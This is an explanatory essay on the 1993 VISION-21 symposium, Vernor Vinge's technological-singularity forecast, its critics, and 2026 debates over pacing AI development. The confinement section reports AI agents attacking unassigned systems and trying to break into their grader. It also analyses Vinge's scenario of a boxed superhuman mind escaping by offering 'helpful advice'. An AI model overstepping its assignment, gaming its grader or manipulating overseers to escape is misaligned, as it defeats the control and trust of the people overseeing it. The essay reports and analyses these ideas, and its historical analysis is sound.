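# The VISION-21 symposium of 1993: Vinge's technological singularity and the other forecasts

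## The symposium and its published record

VISION-21 was a symposium on far-future technology held in Westlake, Ohio, near Cleveland, on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. The symposium's full title was "Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace", and its speakers discussed robots, virtual reality, the exploration of Mars and the future of machine intelligence.

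People remember the meeting chiefly for a talk by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In the essay he presented, "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future fail.

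Most of what anyone can now learn about the two-day symposium comes from its proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). The volume, Conference Publication 10129, is dated December 1993 and runs to almost 300 pages. It contains the invited papers, thirteen contributed papers, notes from the workshops and a transcript of the panel discussion.

### The group behind the meeting

VISION-21 was first the name of a volunteer group at NASA Lewis. One of its members, Marc Millis, explained in the proceedings why the laboratory needed such a group. He based his argument on the S-curve, a chart of a technology's progress against the effort put into it, which he adapted from R. Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. At first, much effort yields little progress. Then a breakthrough shows that the technology is useful, and progress is quick as different versions appear and spread. As the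 technology nears its physical limits, further effort yields almost no progress. Going further requires a different technology, with a new S-curve. Millis wrote that mastery of sails and rigging did not produce the steamship, nor did mastery of the vacuum tube produce the transistor.

An established institution is worst placed to switch to a new technology just when it should. Its expertise is in its existing technology, which it would rather refine or put to new uses than replace. Replacements therefore tend to come from outside. Millis wanted Lewis to be an exception, and he thought informal groups could develop an idea until it was firm enough for the laboratory's ordinary planning. The VISION-21 group ran small forums for this purpose. Listeners filled in a worksheet, noting first what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, then what was wrong with it, and finally any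 suggestions. Millis admitted that these efforts had not yet produced a breakthrough. All his examples are replacements that succeeded, so the S-curve gives a reason to look for alternatives but very little help in choosing among them.

Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, wrote, "Visionaries are an endangered species." He complained that researchers were being told their work must lead to a product on the market within three years or face cancellation.

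The group's first symposium, in 1990, was titled "Space Travel for the Next Millennium". One of its papers, Anderson's *Advanced interdisciplinary technologies* (1990), was a set of slides from NASA headquarters on subjects such as technology derived from biological systems and tethered probes for the atmosphere. The 1993 meeting also took a long view and, according to the abstract, aimed to stimulate thinking about the technologies that people would need to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years". But the subject had moved from spacecraft to computers. Landis called the computer the outstanding new tool of the century and expected scientists who did not adopt it to become obsolete, which partly explains why a space laboratory invited a talk on superhuman intelligence.

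### Advertising, programme and attendance

The organisers advertised the symposium on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups. On 11 November 1992, Herb Schilling, who worked at Lewis, posted *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* for readers interested in computer graphics and robotics (Schilling, 1992). He promised talks, workshops and a project in which Cleveland students would work with a lunar rover robot. His list of speakers included Richard Voss, who researched fractal geometry at IBM.

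By 31 December, Myron Krueger had replaced Voss on the programme. *Vision 21 Symposium Announcement and Call for Papers* (Chen, 1992), sent to a discussion group on virtual worlds, billed Krueger as "considered the godfather of virtual reality". Jack Chen had also added "Virtual Reality" to the symposium's title and moved the deadline for abstracts back by a month. Admission cost $120, or $175 after the middle of February. Both this announcement and the earlier one introduced Vinge as a mathematician and the author of the science fiction works *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and neither mentioned the Singularity.

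The committee wanted keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields, and it found four:

- Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was a leading roboticist and had been among the first to propose several uses of tethers for transport in orbit.
- Vinge combined mathematics and computing with fiction.
- Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center worked both on remotely controlled robots and on Mars.
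- Krueger, of the Artificial Reality Corporation, was a founder of virtual reality who treated it as an art as well as a technology.

John Dalton of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center spoke at the banquet about information systems for research on global change, but he submitted no paper.

Other participants presented their ideas on posters, so that they could answer questions in as much detail as a visitor wanted. The topics ranged from a planned simulator for rocket engines, described by Ken Davidian of Lewis, to a proposal by Scott Galloway, from Thunder Bay in Ontario, for an organisation to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way. There were eight workshops, four on each day. The keynote speakers also held a panel discussion, with Landis asking the questions, and the transcript closes the proceedings.

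The attendee list names 75 people. About half were NASA staff, and eleven more worked for contractors such as Sverdrup Technology, Landis's employer. But the list begins at the letter D. It omits Sheila Bailey, the general chairman, and Mike Binder, whom a note-taker recorded at the workshop on space propulsion. A page of surnames from A to C is probably missing, so attendance was somewhat higher than 75.

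The record is also inconsistent about the location. The committee's foreword places the symposium at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, but the abstract, which also appears in NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), places it at the Lewis Research Center itself. The hotel is almost certainly right, since Schilling had advertised it in November.

### What "cyberspace" and "virtual reality" meant in 1993

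Moravec gave the most careful definitions of telepresence, virtual reality and cyberspace, in a text for his own workshop. He asked readers to imagine a harness that controls everything the wearer senses and measures everything the wearer does. In telepresence, the harness connects to a distant humanoid robot, and the wearer sees through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs. In virtual reality, a computer simulation of a body and its surroundings replaces the robot. Moravec used "cyberspace" for something much larger, a computer network that most of the inhabited universe might one day become, with programs and copied human minds living in it together.

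Few others at the meeting meant anything so ambitious. The two Usenet announcements described cyberspace as something to apply to space propulsion, power and communication. When asked which emerging computing tools might help them, the engineers at the propulsion workshop named better networks, better displays and faster simulations. Stoker needed only telepresence, which she described as a marriage of virtual reality technology with advanced robotics.

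Krueger defined virtual reality narrowly, and the notes of his workshop record "a mild lack of agreement" about what counted. They also say that many listeners had not known that the well-publicised uses of virtual reality were laboratory exercises, and that nobody was selling commercial systems to end users for real applications. The audience's idea of virtual reality in 1993 therefore came partly from publicity.

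### The Singularity before 1993

Writers often trace the Singularity to this meeting. The website Afflictor says Vinge coined the word in the 1993 essay. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* mentions an earlier Vinge article in *Omni* magazine, but dates it to January 1993, two months before the symposium.

Vinge's *Omni* article appeared in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes its central passage in the entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He added that the prospect already troubled some science fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list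 on his web page, he called the article "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

Vinge had used the word "singularity" in public even earlier, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982, as he recalled in a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Moravec, whom he met there for the first time, agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the change would be smooth and quite intelligible to somebody taking part in it. Vinge and Moravec, two of the four keynote speakers at Westlake, had thus had this argument eleven years earlier. The evidence for the panel is Vinge's own memory, but he also gave 1982 as the year in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

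Vinge first presented the essay at VISION-21, but the idea was at least ten years old by then and had already appeared in fiction. Vinge had built his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) around it, and a character in a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, published in the magazine *Analog*, explained the Singularity by name. In the essay, Vinge pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier in a related sense.

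### The first discussion of the essay

Vinge led a workshop on 30 March, the day of his talk. Tim Sarver-Verhey of NASA Lewis took notes, which run to fewer than 200 words. Rob Fisher, a sculptor from Carnegie Mellon, talked with Vinge about powerful computers as tools for artists. Vinge had presented close partnership between people and machines as a more amenable route to the "technological singularity event". Fisher saw these tools as an example of that partnership, and Vinge agreed. Sarver-Verhey and Peter Michaels, also of Lewis, then turned the conversation to the Internet. The group considered whether society might divide into those with access to information and those without. Vinge and Michaels answered that public access was growing and gave the Cleveland Freenet as an example.

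These notes do not mention the end of the human era, but they are too limited to show whether the first audience missed that point or preferred the milder half of the essay, about computers that extend human abilities. They are one man's summary of a conversation of unknown length, they name only four people, and Fisher's subject was the one he would present in his own workshop the next day. At least some of those present had understood the point within a day. In his notes on Moravec's workshop on 31 March, Millis wrote that Vinge had called the arrival of machines more intelligent than people a "Technological Singularity", and that "the big question" was what would then happen to humanity.

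### The versions of the essay

Stewart Brand guest-edited the Summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* and invited Vinge to write about the Singularity for it. In his introduction to Vinge's article, Brand recalled that Vinge said he had just presented a paper on the subject at VISION-21, and that he then revised it and sent it in. The article ran two issues later, in Winter 1993, starting on page 88 and followed by William Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition." The proceedings are dated December 1993, so the two printed versions came out at about the same time.

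Vinge also put the original on his university web page, with nearly the same wording as in the proceedings. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) allows anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole text in any medium, as long as his notice stays on it. This permission probably did more for the essay's circulation than a NASA conference volume could, and Vinge later listed translations into Belorussian and Punjabi.

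The magazine text, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), is shorter and omits the subtitle "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Most of the cuts are asides, such as a daydream about a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, but a few changes affect the argument.

| Subject | Proceedings and web text | *Whole Earth Review* |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment caused by technology | "we are seeing" the old predictions come true | "we will see" them come true |
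| The Internet as a joint tool of people and machines | Progress is fastest here and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else" | Progress is fastest here |
| Rules built into a superhuman mind | Rules "strict enough to be safe" would make the machine less able | Rules "strict enough to be effective" would make it less able |
| The view of Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology | Superhuman machines are near and threaten the human status quo | Superhuman machines are near |
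| The "Meta-Golden Rule" of the mathematician I. J. Good | Discussed, and taken up again at the end | Absent |

The first change turns an observation about 1993 into a forecast, which was easier to defend. The second removes Vinge's suggestion about which route might arrive first. The last matters most for the essay's tone, because Good's rule was one of the few reasons in the original for hoping that superhuman minds might be kind. In Vinge's paraphrase, the rule was to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. In both versions, Vinge would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

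Vinge returned to the text again in 2003. His comments accompany the magazine version in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a chapter of the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. He still thought the range of dates reasonable, and he brought back Good's rule. He also added what he now thought was the strongest argument against the Singularity, which his 1993 discussion had missed: engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never learn to organise it into a mind.

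## Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030

In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected progress to be much faster once those minds did the inventing. They would also invent still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. He called the point at which this begins the Singularity.

Answering a group of critics in 1998, Vinge reduced the idea to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring kinds of progress harder to understand than any past advance. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it is a point at which a simple, smooth model fails, and he did not mean that anything would become infinite. The AI researcher Toby Walsh quibbled with the name for this reason in *The Singularity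 May Never Be Near* (2016). Vinge wrote only of an "exponential runaway", and an exponential function such as 2ᵗ is finite at every moment, whereas 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity because it grows without limit as t approaches 1.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge took this as a comment on ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

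I. J. Good came much closer in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good described a mechanism that involved only machines, whereas Vinge's Singularity is a threshold that a network or an enhanced person could also cross. Later writers have not always distinguished the two. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, uses the word for Good's explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

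### Four routes

Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

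Vinge treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, and Vinge (2010) still called it one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. By then he had added another route, "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through ordinary objects. But in 1993 he admitted that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware had stalled, only the biological route would have remained.

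### Hardware and the human brain

Vinge did not number the steps of his argument, but it has four premises:

1. Computer hardware continues to improve.
2. With enough hardware, people can build a machine of human-level intelligence.
3. Soon afterwards, people or machines build a more intelligent one.
4. More intelligent minds speed up progress, including the making of still better minds.

Vinge based his date largely on the first premise. Hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, but participants at an August 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, disagreed about how far it was from matching a brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the human brain. The majority accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware parity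 was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short.

The date depends heavily on which estimate is right. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes about 66. Counting from 1992, parity comes in 2012 on the first estimate and in 2058 on the last. The majority's range runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. He conceded that if the pessimists about neurons were right, there might never be a Singularity.

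Hardware did keep improving. In 2010 Vinge noted that computers had reached petaflops speeds, at least a thousand trillion operations per second, and still seemed to be keeping to Moravec's projection. Chalmers, writing in the same year, considered software rather than hardware the biggest bottleneck and said that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Vinge had partly allowed for this in 1993. He expected the software to need many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. But he never estimated how long the false starts would last, so knowing when hardware would match the brain gives only a rough earliest date for his forecast.

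Progress over the next few years partly supported Vinge's forecast. By 2016 deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision. Walsh wrote that the gains came mostly from larger data sets and deeper networks, which needed more processing power. He quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that earlier networks had not broken records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough."

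### Whether a machine can think at all

Some critics deny that any amount of hardware would be enough. Vinge named two, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, but did not answer their arguments. He reported that participants in the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological materials. Their agreement is weak evidence because the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

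Chalmers supplied the missing replies. Penrose holds that human thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answered that those processes are still physical, and that Penrose's argument does not rule out building a machine that uses them. Searle holds that a program could duplicate a person's behaviour and still understand nothing. The forecast requires only the behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Chalmers also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. The remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could imitate. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

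At the panel discussion in Westlake, Geoffrey Landis asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. According to the transcript NASA published, Vinge answered that "design" was perhaps too strong a word. He said programmers of the largest systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions and selecting the ones that worked, without understanding every step, and he added that parents do not understand their children either.

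In 1998, Vinge wrote that the Singularity was probably coming if the builders of very powerful systems adopted "non-deterministic, biological approaches", but that he would bet against it if they continued to treat programming as ordinary engineering. Deep learning fits the first description well, since its developers set up a training process and then have to examine what it has produced.

### From human-level to superhuman

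Vinge spent little time on the third premise. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said it was "only a small leap" from machines as smart as people to smarter ones.

Chalmers thinks the size of the leap depends on the method. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. The same is true of copying a brain neuron by neuron, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

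Walsh thought this was the weakest part of the argument. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning systems had become much better at recognising speech, but they had not improved deep learning, and researchers had to do that. He also saw no reason why human intelligence in particular should be a tipping point. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Yet he called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of all, because whether such self-improvement was possible was still speculation.

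Walsh's description of deep learning was fair in 2016 but out of date by 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported on Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. By September 2026 Claude's share of the company's code was over 90%, according to Anthropic's securities filing in October. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes the score as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement, which is a lower standard than beating it. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

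Tests of particular skills show similar growth. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. The non-profit METR measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, based on the time it takes a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. About two years later, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. AI systems thus do a growing share of the work of improving AI, although people still direct most of it.

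### Whether progress would run away

Vinge relied on an analogy for the fourth premise. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. The analogy illustrates the premise vividly but doesn't show how hard each new improvement would be to find.

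Chalmers identified the assumption this argument depends on, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Growth in computer speed could make this happen sooner. If designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but Chalmers doubted that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

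Walsh thought diminishing returns more likely. If the first improvement raises intelligence by half and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds double the starting level. Yampolskiy countered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., in which the steps keep shrinking but the sum grows without limit. However, the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, so progress of this kind would not resemble an explosion.

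Walsh also cited Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the deeper researchers go into a subject, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Walsh's other objections, based on the laws of physics and on problems that no computer can solve, are weaker, because a mind could be subject to those limits and still far exceed a human one.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judged Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". The case for proportionality is also far from conclusive. Chalmers's main evidence was that fairly small differences between people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can decide whether anyone designs a computer at all. The figures from 2026 are only suggestive. The Next Web noted that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling every seven months and then began to double about every four. This speedup would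 follow from the fourth premise, but heavier spending on computers could also have caused it.

Walsh objected only to the runaway. He too expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, and thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves, "painfully".

### The two dates

Only one of Vinge's two deadlines has passed. In the abstract of his essay, he predicted "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. In the main text, he predicted the intelligence itself within the same period. He then mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. To keep his own forecast from always being thirty years away, Vinge added a window of 2005 to 2030.

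The thirty-year forecast in the main text failed, since nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by March 2023. The abstract is harder to judge because it forecasts only the means to create one. Someone could argue that the chips and training methods of 2023 were those means, but this could be proved only if they were later used to create a superhuman intelligence.

The 2030 deadline is still four years away. It is a looser commitment, since Vinge said only that a later date would surprise him. He repeated it in 2010, when friends asked whether the Singularity was on schedule. Chalmers, more cautious, said that year that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Walsh's 2016 estimate points to a date between 2046 and 2056. Vinge's date looks less far-fetched now than it did when Chalmers and Walsh wrote, given how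 much AI research AI systems were doing by late 2026.

### Signs of approach

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as superhuman intelligence approached, until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a partial check on this forecast, based on about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Automation has therefore reached skilled work, but people have kept the higher-level part. The evidence about an elite is mixed. Claude did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise, but people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks.

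Vinge also expected technological unemployment. In 1998 he specified that it would have to be true and persistent, not just jobs moving to new sectors. The coding sessions cannot show this, because a programmer who hands work to Claude still has a job. Vinge added another sign, that the most effective research groups would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is a step in that direction.

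Vinge's remaining sign was that ideas, even radical ones, would spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He joked that he might be losing his imagination. The idea of the Singularity is a counterexample because it spread slowly. His article in *Omni* appeared in 1983, and Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC that AI might redesign itself and supersede humanity, which Walsh quotes, came in December 2014.

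### Signs of failure

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

Hardware did not level off on that schedule. Walsh wrote in 2016 that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975. But Vinge continued to take the possibility of failure seriously. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then bring twice the gain of a thousandfold one.

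In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how this failure might unfold. In his scenario, writing software remains a job for software engineers, and projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail too badly for any amount of money to disguise. Customers lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He then sketched three very long-term futures: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and repeated cycles of collapse and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

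By late 2026, events had departed from this sequence at its first step. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and people who were not software engineers were using it to make working programs.

### What would count as success

Vinge never said what would settle whether his forecast was right. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 exchange, gave up trying to get a more precise claim from him. In a message that Michael Lorrey quoted in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

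An audience member at Westlake asked the panel how people would recognise a higher intelligence. "We would kill it," said Myron Krueger, according to NASA's transcript. Moravec said it would thoroughly beat people, for instance in business. An audience member objected that people could no more conceive of a greater intelligence than a rose bush can understand the deer eating it. Moravec replied that any practical criterion, even one as restricted as chess, removes the problem. Under the chess criterion, any strong chess program would be superhuman, which is plainly not what Vinge was forecasting.

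In 2007 Vinge described the Singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Together with his 1993 definition, this gives a reasonable two-part test. By the end of 2030, some machine, network or enhanced person would have to outdo the best people across the whole range of intellectual and creative work. Such minds would also have to drive progress, so that research would hardly slow down if people stopped directing it. Neither condition held in December 2026. If only the first were met, Vinge would be right about superhuman intelligence, and Walsh would be right about the absence of runaway progress.

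In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end are open to debate. People might therefore still dispute his forecast even if it proves correct.

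## Whether people could prevent, control or join superhuman minds

Vinge thought people could neither prevent superhuman minds nor control them. He had more hope that people might become such minds themselves, and much of his 1993 essay is about how they could begin to do so. Hans Moravec also expected people to join the machines, but he argued at the symposium that those who did would not stay human for long.

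### Prevention

Vinge argued in a single paragraph that trying to prevent superhuman minds would fail. He wrote that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

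That last claim goes well beyond the argument. Competitive advantage explains why nobody wants to stop alone, but Vinge assumed without argument that governments that were all afraid would also fail to agree to stop together and inspect one another's laboratories.

By 2026 many of the people building AI accepted the first part of this reasoning. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They still asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

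Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the governments of those countries to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems behave as intended.

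Amodei (2026), in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. These states are the "someone else" in Vinge's argument. But Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

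The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity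 alone does not measure how far a model exceeds people.

Vinge's argument would not apply to agreed limits, since nobody would be slowing down alone, but such limits may violate American competition law. Vinge had imagined laws against building the machines but did not consider that a law might forbid companies from agreeing to build them more slowly. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

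The measures that Anthropic took on its own change very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran them through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thought this a slight underestimate. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

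*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model, so its result is not independent confirmation. It also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

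How long one company could wait without being overtaken depends on how close its rivals are. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the comments, Roger Dearnaley explained that a company that fears the technology might still continue if it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, because stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. Vinge's argument relied only on greed or ambition, but Dearnaley's also applies to people with good intentions.

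Lifland started from the same short lead over China but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, so the United States should pause AI research at once to buy time and show that it was serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The disagreement is therefore about whether a deal is possible. Vinge assumed that it was not, and governments had not tested that assumption by December 2026. Vinge's weaker claim, that competitors will not stop alone, had held up well.

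### Confinement and rules

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman minds physically or build rules into them, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge rejected both methods.

Vinge based his objection to confinement on weak superhumanity, the less exotic of two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind works like a human one but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

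Vinge argued that even weak superhumanity would be enough for an escape. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends a minute reading a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, within some years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to the prisoner.

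The arithmetic shows that the prisoner has plenty of time. Vinge also assumed that it wants to leave, that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check, and that they neither slow it down nor set an equally fast machine to watch it. But if the masters take a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply, so its speed gives it far more time to think but hardly any more information to learn from. Vinge's case is strongest on the assumption that the masters will act on the advice, because the machine is useless to them if they don't, so they will be tempted to.

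Amodei's September essay has some evidence on the first. He described a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. These agents went far outside their assignment even though they were not superhuman, and we don't need to suppose that they longed for freedom to explain it.

Vinge objected on economic grounds to controlling machines with rules, an approach he called "Asimov's Laws" after the rules that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition among people would favour the more dangerous model. But he gave no evidence that safety must reduce ability so much, or that buyers would always prefer the abler machine. A customer might well pay more for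 one that reliably follows instructions.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on competition sometimes rewarding caution. He wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own firm, and he conceded that commercial pressure against caution is very real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

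### How superhuman minds might treat people

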